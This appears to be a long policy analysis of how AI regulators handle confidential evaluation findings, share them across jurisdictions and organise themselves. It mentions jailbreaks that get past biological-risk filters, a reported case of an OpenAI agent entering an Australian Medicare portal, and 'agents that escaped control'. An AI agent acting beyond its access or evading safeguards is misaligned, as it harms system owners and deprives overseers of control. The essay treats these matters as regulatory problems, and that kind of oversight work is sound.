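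A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show the regulator mathematically that a particular model produced particular answers, without revealing the weights or relying on a trusted chip. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported producing such a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, 500 prompts would take about five days, and a frontier model would probably take far longer. Methods have improved since, but even an instant proof wouldn't show that the questions were hard or that the tested model is the one the company sells.

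For now, an AI regulator could combine on-site review with fingerprints, strict access limits and an isolated facility for its own dangerous tests. Its systems would store its findings and the fingerprints, and the developers would keep the evidence. Enclaves are worth testing for routine evaluations, because reusing the same secret questions on each new model would otherwise expose the questions.

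### When a finding becomes a state secret

The government can go beyond confidentiality and classify a finding as a state secret. Under a 2009 executive order, American officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. A jailbreak found in a government test could qualify, while the results of a developer's private uplift trial normally wouldn't. Information about nuclear weapon design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it no matter who produces it.

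A person generally needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a specific reason to see a classified finding. Passing it to anyone else can be a crime. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do. Allied regulators would need a separate agreement with the United States. In a lawsuit, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, so the poisoned neighbour could lose access to the evidence.

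Classifying a weakness can also make it harder to fix. Suppose a government tester finds a prompt that gets a complete anthrax recipe past a developer's filter, and an official classifies the finding. The engineer who maintains the filter may be a foreign national with no clearance, so she can't be told about the weakness she needs to fix. Intelligence agencies sometimes handle this by writing a second version of a report that leaves out the most sensitive details. A regulator could do the same by telling the engineer which kind of prompt worked but not what the model answered.

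Nguyen and colleagues propose setting up three tiers of disclosure before the first classified finding. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and only cleared officials would see classified details of a model's capabilities. For the anthrax prompt, the public might learn that the biological safeguard had failed, the developer would receive the prompt, and the exact help the model gave would stay classified. A small group of cleared intelligence staff could use their knowledge of real threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests itself.

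Nguyen and colleagues want the tiers in place from the start because national-security labels tend to spread when nobody has defined their limits. This seems to be happening already, given the White House's classified testing thresholds and the reported pause in CAISI's public reports. But they don't explain who would assign a finding to a tier or who could overrule that choice. The 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, yet the officials applying it may be the ones who made the mistake. A law could require a written reason and an expiry date for each classified detail, and require the regulator to publish the conclusion unless the conclusion itself was dangerous.

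### Secret ratings, delayed criticism and redacted reports

Existing regulators differ greatly in how much they publish about the companies they inspect. US bank supervisors grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5, and the bank may not reveal its grade. The supervisors publish formal enforcement orders but generally keep milder criticism secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve released much of the file seven weeks later and admitted that its supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

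The better reason for a regulator to keep quiet about a faulty filter is that attackers could exploit it, and this reason mostly disappears once the developer has repaired the filter. Bank ratings are usually kept secret because a bad grade could start a run and destroy a bank that might have recovered. That argument doesn't apply to AI developers, since losing customers doesn't make a developer's model more dangerous.

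The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in particular audits but doesn't name the audited companies. It keeps criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction in that time, the criticisms stay private permanently. If not, the PCAOB can publish them. In October 2011 it published criticisms of Deloitte that came from a 2007 inspection.

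The threat of publication probably encourages firms to fix problems. Albert Nagy reported in 2014 that smaller audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published criticisms they had failed to address, so firms have a financial reason to avoid publication. But the public never learns about the faults that a firm corrected, and can't tell whether the PCAOB accepted a poor correction.

An AI regulator would have to change the PCAOB's rule in two ways. Twelve months is too long because developers often replace a model sooner. The rule also makes a criticism public only when the problem remains, which for a jailbreak is the most dangerous time to publish the method. The regulator could instead give a developer 60 days to fix a biological safeguard and, if it was still inadequate, announce that without revealing the prompt. After the repair, the regulator could publish how long it took and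 how serious the fault had been.

The FRONTIER Act would make more information public than either system. Within 30 days of receiving its assessment from an IVO, a licensed private assessor, a developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and give reasons for the redactions. It could redact only as much as was reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The bill doesn't require redactions in the annual compliance audits to meet that test.

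The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could object that a redaction in an IVO's report was too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to review it and could read the full report in private. The bill doesn't explicitly require the developer to restore the text if the objection succeeds, though publishing an improperly redacted report could probably lead to a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

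A journalist or a victim couldn't start this review. Normally, someone whose FOIA request is denied can ask a judge to check whether the agency was right to withhold the record. The bill exempts IVO assessments from FOIA entirely, so any public challenge would depend on an official willing to make it.

The bill has a more serious gap in its publication rules. If an IVO decides that its earlier favourable assessment no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary, but the duty to publish covers only regular assessments. The favourable assessment could therefore stay on the developer's website for months after the IVO had withdrawn its conclusion. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to post a notice of the change within a few days, even if the details remained secret.

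### Does secrecy hide a weak regulator?

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank showed that secrecy can hide a regulator's weakness as well as a company's. An AI regulator could find a faulty filter, accept repeated excuses from the developer and face no criticism until someone got hurt. Outside checks can reduce this risk, but some of the usual ones are much better than others at detecting leniency.

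Courts are probably the least useful for this purpose. A developer that thinks a finding is too harsh can sue, but a member of the public usually can't challenge one that is too generous. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

Legislative committees can ask for confidential files and question officials in private. After the OCC's breach, committees in both the House and the Senate demanded more information. But legislators often act only after the press reports a failure, and they may not know which files to request. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual report to Congress and the President on critical safety incidents, starting by January 2028, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

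Aggregated figures can reveal information about individual firms. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publishes the number of banks on its secret problem list and their total assets. At the end of 2022, the list contained 39 banks with total assets of about $47 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion, so outsiders could later work out that it had not been on the list. There are about five frontier developers, so anonymity is harder to preserve, and officials might make an incident report too vague to be useful. The regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing figures about its own work, such as how many assessments it completed, how long developers took to fix faults, and how often a second team disagreed with the first.

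Inspectors general, who audit government agencies from within, can read the secret files and publish their conclusions. SIFMA cites a 2025 report in which an inspector general found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not properly limit access to confidential supervisory information. Federal law also requires an inspector general to investigate when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. An AI law could similarly require an investigation whenever a model that had passed an assessment caused a serious incident, so that the regulator couldn't decide for itself whether its own failure deserved attention.

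This check depends on the inspector general keeping her job. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who had sued. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could investigate instead if the law gave it access to the classified files.

Whistleblowers inside the regulator may be the best source of evidence about leniency. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before the bank dismissed her in 2012. In excerpts that journalists published in 2014, supervisors hesitated to confront Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, but the Senate held a hearing on whether regulators were too close to the banks.

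Segarra's lawsuit failed because a judge ruled that the whistleblower law covered violations of laws and regulations, and that the supervisory letter at the centre of her complaint was only guidance. Much of an AI regulator's early work would also rely on guidance, so a law that protects its staff should cover reports that colleagues ignored guidance. The law should give the same protection to employees of IVOs. It should also name someone with the right clearance, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, to whom both groups can take classified evidence without committing a crime.

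## Sharing findings between jurisdictions without publishing them

Developers usually release a frontier model in many countries at once, so a fault that one regulator finds usually exists in the other countries too. Suppose a British regulator discovers that prompts framed as fiction get past a developer's filter for biological risks. Officials in Brussels, Washington and Canberra would want to know, because someone in their jurisdictions could use the same trick. But each copy of the finding that the British regulator sends abroad comes under laws it doesn't control.

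### Six steps in a lawful exchange

The regulator needs a disclosure gateway, a legal provision that lets it pass confidential information to a named recipient for a stated purpose. Without one, an official who emails the prompt to Brussels may be breaking the law. The regulator should then check that the recipient's laws and computer systems can protect the prompt.

The two sides also have to agree on how the prompt may be used. Brussels might be allowed to use it to test the version of the model sold in Europe, but not to help a European competitor. Under originator control, Brussels may not pass the prompt to anyone else, such as the French government, without London's consent. If a court, a parliament or a journalist demands the file, Brussels has to warn London early enough for it to object. Finally, the agreement needs some remedy for a leak.

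The remedy for a leak is usually the weakest part of a sharing agreement. A regulator can prosecute its own staff for leaking, but it can't fine a foreign government. Often it can only stop sharing, which leaves both sides knowing less.

### Trade secrets in medicines inspections

Since 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has exchanged confidential information with the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU. For years the FDA had to remove trade secrets from what it sent unless the company agreed to share them. An inspection report describes how a factory makes a drug, so these redactions could remove much of what a European inspector needed.

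In 2012, Congress expanded the FDA's power to share information with foreign governments. The FDA may now share trade secrets with a foreign government if its commissioner certifies that the government has the legal authority and a demonstrated ability to protect them. A written agreement must limit the recipient's use of inspection information to civil regulation. The recipient must also keep the trade secrets confidential until the company agrees to their release or the US government declares a relevant public health emergency. The FDA did not reach such an agreement with the EU until August 2017.

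The two sides also rely on each other's factory inspections. They first agreed to this in 1998 but never fully carried out the agreement. Under a revised version, the FDA assessed each EU member state's inspectorate, and by July 2019 it had accepted all 28.

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency reported that hackers had broken into its systems. They stole documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and put some online, and the agency said that someone had altered some of the emails before publication. If hackers leaked an altered version of a shared AI finding, the regulator that wrote it might be unable to correct the forgery without publishing the original.

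### Supervisory colleges for international banks

A supervisory college is a standing group of the regulators that oversee one international bank. The regulator in the bank's home country normally leads it. Large banks often have a core college for the most important regulators and a wider one for the rest, so the regulator in a country with a single small branch doesn't see everything.

One of the earliest colleges failed badly. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in about 70 countries through separate companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, while its managers worked largely from London. Regulators formed a college for it in the late 1980s, which grew to eight members. No member supervised the whole group, so each could assume that another member had the missing information. Regulators closed the bank in July 1991 after its auditors reported massive fraud.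 The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded in 1992 by calling for every international bank to have one capable home supervisor and allowing other countries to restrict any bank that didn't.

AI oversight could easily go wrong in the same way. Regulators in London might have test results for the biological filter, those in Brussels a set of incident reports, and those in California a list of agents that escaped control. Each file might look tolerable on its own but not when read with the others. A home supervisor for OpenAI or Anthropic would have to be American, but the United States has no federal regulator with binding powers over them.

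### Audit inspections in China

The PCAOB must inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For several years it struggled to do this even in friendly countries, because European regulators wanted information in return and the PCAOB had no legal authority to send it. Congress granted that authority in 2010. To receive information, a foreign regulator must assure the PCAOB that it will keep the information confidential, and must describe its information systems and its country's disclosure laws. The PCAOB reached an agreement with Britain within months and resumed inspections there.

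China was much harder, because its government refused inspections for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets. An agreement in 2013 let the PCAOB request audit documents for investigations, but the Board complained that it received too little. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese company listed in New York, admitted that staff had fabricated sales. Congress then passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row, and later cut the period to two years.

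In August 2022, with roughly 200 Chinese companies at risk of losing their American listings, American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement. It allowed the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. Inspectors could view some sensitive material, such as personal data, but not take it away. In describing the agreement, China put more emphasis on the role of its own officials, who would pass on the papers and take part in the interviews.

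The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and inspected eight audits by two firms. It found serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and in three of four at PwC in Hong Kong. China had real concerns about confidentiality, but a fairly simple viewing procedure resolved many of them once refusal carried serious consequences. The EU could make a similar threat, because it can restrict a model that it hasn't been able to examine. But carrying out the threat would also harm European customers, who would lose the model.

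### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has safeguards agreements with about 190 states and carries out roughly 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year. Its standard agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers a facility's design particularly sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises without taking them away. The agency publishes general conclusions every year but keeps most details about individual states confidential.

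The IAEA's member states often leak its confidential reports. Those on Iran's nuclear programme often reach news agencies on the day the agency sends them to its 35-member board. More seriously, the agency concluded in 2025 that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022 that Iranian officials used such documents in the mid-2000s to prepare answers for inspectors. An AI developer that obtained a regulator's list of suspicions could prepare its answers in the same way.

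In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules. It would grow out of the network of government AI institutes, and only countries with certified regimes could import the most advanced chips. Access to those chips would give governments a reason to join, much as access to the American stock market did for China. Belfield argues that AI is easier to control than nuclear material because some stages of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. But the chip-exporting countries would have most of the power, and the agency would hold confidential information from every member. One monitoring method he mentions would reveal much less, because an auditor could check whether a chip was busy without learning what it was computing.

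### When the recipient's law reaches the copy

A foreign regulator can promise to protect a document, but its own country's law may override the promise. American bank supervisors acknowledge this. They may share files with foreign counterparts that agree to keep them confidential "to the extent possible under applicable law".

In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The British government had argued that only the United States could release them. This principle, known as originator control, was a firm understanding between the two governments, but it did not bind the judges. The court was influenced by an American judge's earlier publication of similar findings. American officials were still unhappy, and in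 2013 Parliament limited the courts' power to order such disclosures.

Parliamentary demands for documents can be even harder to resist. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee investigating Facebook learned that the founder of Six4Three, an app company suing Facebook in California, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The committee made him hand them over and published about 250 pages.

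Public-records laws differ too. The European Medicines Agency releases many clinical study reports that the FDA would normally withhold, and the EU's highest court upheld that practice in 2020. Under the EU's general rules on access to documents, an institution must usually consult an outside body before releasing a document that body supplied, but it needs the body's consent only if the document is classified at one of the higher levels. A British regulator that sent an EU institution an unclassified report on a jailbreak would therefore depend on the exceptions for public security, international relations and commercial interests to keep it confidential. Those exceptions would probably protect the jailbreak prompt, but they might not protect a paragraph about how long the developer took to reply.

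Under American banking law, a US banking agency can't normally be compelled to disclose information from a foreign supervisor if that supervisor states in writing that publication would break its own country's law. Such information is also exempt from FOIA. The protection doesn't apply against Congress or in cases brought by the US government. An AI law could copy this clause almost word for word, which would give foreign regulators more reason to share their findings with the US.

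### Copies in the American states

Sharing within the United States raises the same problem. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House, would send developers' confidential reports and the IVOs' assessments to state attorneys general who opt in. One clause would give them redacted assessments, but another appears to give them the full versions.

A good argument for involving the states is that the federal government shouldn't be "a single point of failure", as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) put it when defending a similar arrangement in the June draft. If a federal official ignored a report about a faulty biological filter, an attorney general in California or New York could still act on it.

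But nothing in the July text, including its FOIA exemption, protects the states' copies from disclosure under state records laws. The bill would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in certain areas, but records laws bind state officials, and the bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws that don't target developers.

The protection would therefore vary from state to state. California exempts the attorney general's investigation files from disclosure, but a report sent automatically might not count as part of an investigation. The exemption for incident reports in SB 53, the state's AI law, may not cover a copy of a federal one. New York protects commercial information if its release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. The US Supreme Court has dropped that test for federal records. Under Florida's constitution, only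 the legislature can create exemptions, and it needs a two-thirds vote.

Most states would probably find a reason to withhold a working jailbreak, since publishing it would be dangerous. They are much less likely to have grounds for withholding a report that a developer ignored a warning in April. The poisoned neighbour from the earlier example could request the records in several states and would need only one to agree. She could also subpoena an attorney general's copy in a state court, where the federal rules that let agencies refuse subpoenas don't apply.

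The bill doesn't limit what the states may do with the reports either. Attorneys general often hire private law firms to run large cases, and those firms may also represent victims suing the same company. Unless the bill states what the reports may be used for and bans passing them on, a developer's confidential disclosure could reach a plaintiff's lawyer through an attorney general.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is a precedent for sharing findings with states while keeping them confidential. It covers information about weaknesses in systems such as power grids that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department shares it with a state, the state can't release it under its own records law or pass it on without the company's written consent, and may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute crime. Federal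 employees who leak it can go to prison. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law restricting what states do with drivers' personal details. A condition on officials who choose to receive federal reports should be easier to defend.

None of the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford note in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". California can already avoid some of the duplicate reporting that would follow, because its emergency services office can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then meet its state duty by following the federal rule. This works best if the state can still see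 the federal report, so the missing confidentiality clause matters here too.

### What AI bodies have exchanged so far

The clearest gateway for AI is Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act. It lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU where necessary, provided that they have a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. The article leaves originator control, notice of legal demands and remedies to that arrangement. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced such an arrangement for frontier models. The British AI Security Institute and America's CAISI may not count as regulatory authorities, because they have no binding powers.

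The FRONTIER Act has no gateway for sharing information with foreign governments. A cautious lawyer might read its need-to-know rule for incident reports as excluding officials abroad. The bill's emergency powers don't provide for telling foreign governments either. The Commerce Secretary could provisionally suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, and would have to notify congressional committees within three days. The duty to publish applies only to final orders, so an allied government could see a model disappear from its hospitals and get no official explanation for weeks.

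According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the June draft that preceded the bill instead directed two US agencies to lead efforts to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments to support AI research and development. A research partnership doesn't by itself allow anyone to send a developer's secrets abroad.

The government institutes have done more than the legislation might suggest. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share information, exchange staff and test models together. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. In 2025 both institutes also tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said CAISI found two security flaws that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company fixed them within one business day.

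These exchanges worked because the developers agreed to them. Consent is the simplest gateway, and the FDA also uses it when a company wants two agencies to discuss its product. But a developer may be less willing to agree when the finding is embarrassing, which is when a regulator most needs a gateway.

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation. For its first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. The exercise was useful for learning how small differences in method change the results, but it didn't require anyone to protect a secret. Later exercises have also concentrated on methods. The public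 record contains many shared methods and a few joint results, but hardly any evidence of one government sending another a developer's confidential file without the developer's help. Some such sharing may happen through intelligence channels, where outsiders wouldn't see it.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. MeriTalk reports that on 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed something similar, which she compared to the Cold War "red phone", and ways for allies to share safety information. No message sent through the US-China channel appears to be public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it works.

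The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START nuclear arms treaty, using fixed formats for events such as moving a missile. Neither side had to explain much or trust the other's motives. An AI channel could work the same way, with a short form giving the affected system, the time, whether the agent is still active, and a contact. But it would still depend on the other government responding. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

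### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The company knew about it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened.

OpenAI took at least a month to learn what its agent had done, then another 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out, to tell the government. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of an incident can shorten only the second delay.

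| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian data-breach scheme | The organisation holding the data tells the privacy regulator | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | Only if the agency had noticed the access itself |
| California's SB 53 | Developer tells the state's emergency office | 15 days | Probably not, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury |
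| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developer tells the AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Perhaps, but Brussels would have no clear duty to tell Canberra |
| FRONTIER Act, if in force | Developer tells the Under Secretary | 72 hours | Perhaps, as a loss of control, but the bill doesn't mention foreign governments |
| A duty to warn the victim | Developer tells whoever runs the affected system | For example, 72 hours | Yes |

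The first four rules share a weakness, because each either places the duty on an organisation that may not know anything happened or sends the report to a government that isn't affected. Under a duty to warn the victim within 72 hours, Canberra would have received the notice between 4 August and 3 September, one to five weeks earlier. Such a duty also needs no confidentiality agreement. Australia most needed to know which portal the agent had entered, when, and what it had seen or changed, and most of those facts concerned its own system.

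To shorten the first delay, a regulator could require companies to check agents' activity logs for contact with outside systems, perhaps within a few days of each run, and use inspections to confirm that they do. An embedded evaluator who could read those logs might also have noticed the access in June or July. But the evaluator would have needed permission to tell Australia, and agreements with developers usually deal more with what evaluators may publish than with whom they may warn.

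National cybersecurity agencies also routinely warn each other about intrusions, and Australia and the United States are particularly close partners. If OpenAI had told the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, in August, an official there could have called a counterpart in Canberra the same day. This would have been a good fallback if OpenAI hadn't known whom to contact, though a direct warning would still have been quicker. Australia might later have wanted more, such as the agent's full transcript or details of how OpenAI trained it, which could contain trade secrets and would need a proper gateway.

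### Why governments hold back

Classification is the most obvious obstacle. Even a close ally that has the necessary security agreement may lack cleared staff in the right office.

Export controls can apply to unclassified findings as well. American rules generally don't restrict published information, but sending unpublished technical details about controlled biological agents or equipment abroad may require a licence. Showing them to a foreign colleague in an American office can also count as an export. Keeping findings confidential therefore creates a legal problem that publishing them would avoid. Exceptions cover some transfers to cooperating governments, and a regulator should find out whether its test results qualify before it needs to share them urgently, such as when a jailbreak is already circulating.

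Commercial rivalry makes governments and companies wary of each other. A developer may worry that a foreign regulator will favour a local competitor, or that an official who has seen the developer's secrets will later join that competitor and pass them on. Governments may also be reluctant to disclose faults in their own successful developers. Separating the people who receive foreign files from those who promote the national industry would help with both problems. The EU AI Office does both jobs, so it would have to separate them internally.

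Past inspections can also create distrust. United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s, and in 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to gather intelligence for itself. The Security Council replaced the inspection body later that year. China and the United States would each have similar suspicions about any AI inspection that involved the other's officials.

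Allies have milder doubts. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards, so they would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. This seems sensible for decisions about how to test models, where allies could contribute a lot and no secrets are involved. But a seat shouldn't automatically include access to every developer's files, because each government with access is another possible source of leaks.

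### Full reports, bare findings and mutual recognition

Regulators don't always need to send everything. A British regulator with a finding about the biological filter could choose among three forms of sharing.

| What the regulator shares | What the recipient can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, with the prompt and the model's answers | Repeat the test and look for related faults | A leak would expose a working attack |
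| Bare finding, such as "the biological filter failed on 3 June and the developer has fixed it" | Ask the developer questions and run its own tests | The recipient can't tell whether the finding is right |
| Mutual recognition, in which it accepts the other's assessment as its own | Avoid repeating the work | One regulator's mistake spreads to every country that relies on it |

Bare findings are the best choice for urgent warnings because they contain little worth stealing and an official can often send them within hours. They are much more useful if the recipient has its own power to demand the remaining information from the developer. The EU AI Office could do this after a two-sentence warning from London, but an Australian official with no such power would have to rely on the developer's cooperation.

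Sharing a full report is worth the risk when the recipient has to repeat a test or when the two regulators disagree. The British regulator could reduce that risk by letting European staff read the prompt in a secure room in London, or by running the Europeans' own variations of it and sending back only the results. The arrangement for Chinese audit papers suggests that viewing without copying can satisfy both sides, although it becomes tedious if officials need the file every week.

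Mutual recognition saves the most work. If an American, a British and a European regulator each spent 100 person-weeks on the same model, two of them could save most of that time by relying on the third's work. This would also mean fewer copies of the most dangerous files. Medicines provide some evidence that good regulators reach similar answers. Mwango Kashoki and colleagues reported in 2020 that the American and European agencies had agreed on more than 90% of 107 applications to sell new medicines. But those agencies had decades of shared practice and large clinical trials to read, while AI evaluators still disagree about how many attempts a jailbreak test should include.

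Recognition can also break down quickly. Aviation regulators had long relied on the FAA's approval of American aircraft, but after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA did. The European regulator later did its own review and cleared the plane to fly again about two months after the FAA had. This independent review was valuable because the FAA had missed the fault, and it would have been impossible if regulators elsewhere had cut their engineering teams to save money.

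AI regulators could begin by accepting only each other's measurements. One might accept another's measurement of how often a filter refuses dangerous requests but decide for itself whether that rate is good enough for release. Before relying on each other's measurements, they could have each institute test the same model, in which researchers have secretly planted a weakness. An institute that missed it would have to improve its methods before others relied on its work. The network's joint exercises on open models would suit this trial well, because members could assess each other's competence before having to share confidential information.

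## Five ways to organise the regulator

Other governments can rely on American test results only if someone in the United States has the authority to produce them. Current laws and proposals include five forms of regulator: a government supervisor, an industry body under government supervision, private verifiers with a government licence, a government institute that tests models by agreement, and a regulator inside a larger executive body, which the EU already has. They differ mainly in who decides that a safeguard is inadequate and who can make the developer fix it. A single law can combine several forms.

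### A government supervisor

In this form, officials examine developers directly and decide what must change. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets out one detailed version. ARI's plan would cover any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model using 10²⁶ or more computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

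ARI separates checking whether a developer complies with its published safety framework from judging whether the framework is adequate. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to run 200 test prompts on the biological filter before each release. An examiner would check that the developer ran all 200, then judge whether 200 prompts are enough and whether any of them were framed as fiction. ARI would let private firms help check compliance if a healthy market for them develops, but it would never delegate judgements of adequacy, because those shape the next set of rules.

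The government would need two kinds of staff. Evaluators would test the models, which can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing. A standing team, like the ones the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks, would examine each developer's practices, which can reveal that the developer never ran its own tests. The regulator would revise its standards on a fixed cycle. It could drop a requirement that better science had made unnecessary, but it could not reduce the margin of safety.

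The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review AI models. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of evaluators would weaken the law.

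The SAFE AI Act, which would require incident reports and impose civil penalties, is at an earlier stage. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office released an outline on 19 November.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go much further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. Bank charters are a reasonable model for licensing, but they are granted by officials rather than legislators. If Congress voted on each large company, lobbying might matter more than test results.

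### A supervised self-regulatory organization

The usual template for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) is FINRA, which regulates securities brokers under the supervision of the SEC. Google proposed a similar body for AI in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Google's proposal would have companies submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

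Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Thomas points out that the SEC has unmatched experience of supervising SROs but can't evaluate a model for biological threats. He would build the supervisor from CAISI's testing staff, keep it in the Commerce Department and separate it from CAISI's parent body, which sets standards but doesn't regulate.

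Thomas's design is the most detailed of these. The SRO's technical staff draft a rule, for example that every biological filter must withstand fictional prompts, and the board votes on it. The rule takes effect only if the supervisor approves it. If the staff draft nothing, the supervisor can demand a proposal by a deadline and impose its own rule if the response is poor. Thomas expects the companies to prefer writing the rule themselves.

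A separate enforcement staff would examine developers and their models, including those used only internally. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle it. It could then go to a formal hearing, and after that appeal to the board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. The SRO would impose milder penalties, such as extra tests, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor. Inside each company, a safety officer might need an SRO licence to sign off an evaluation, which would give her a professional reason to refuse to approve a bad one.

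Much depends on who sits on the board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the industry governors voted together, they would need only two public governors to form a majority of those 22. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from public priorities.

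Thomas would keep a public majority of two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so that no company owned a seat. An independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the choice. He argues that this would produce governors the industry respects. But it would let developers block anyone they expected to be tough, and that drawback seems to outweigh the benefit. The industry governors could instead comment on candidates without a veto.

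### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

For ninety years, Congress could limit the President's power to dismiss the heads of some agencies. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the President to have a good reason, such as neglect of duty, to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress gave members of many other commissions similar protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the trade commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any such reason, and she sued.

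Thomas writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Congress could still give the head of an AI commission a seven-year term, but the President could dismiss her before it ended, even for ruling against a company he favoured. In an order in May 2025, the court had suggested that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because of its unusual structure and history. A new AI regulator could copy the Fed's methods of supervision but would struggle to claim the same exception.

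Thomas therefore thinks independence is no longer a reason to choose one agency over another as supervisor. He relies on the SRO's board for independence instead. The governors would run a private nonprofit, so the President could not dismiss them. Only the board could remove a governor, and staggered terms of more than four years would prevent one administration from replacing all the governors.

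The supervisor would still answer to the President, who could tell it to reject a rule, cut the SRO's budget or veto a candidate for the board. Courts require much of this control, because under the private nondelegation doctrine a private body's rules can't bind anyone without government approval. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law authorising a new SRO for horse racing, mainly because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the SRO's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks.

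Too much government control creates the opposite problem. In a 2010 case, the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB, whose members the SEC appoints, as part of the government, although the law calls it a private corporation. If officials chose most of an AI SRO's board, a court might treat the SRO the same way, and its governors could lose their protection from removal by the President.

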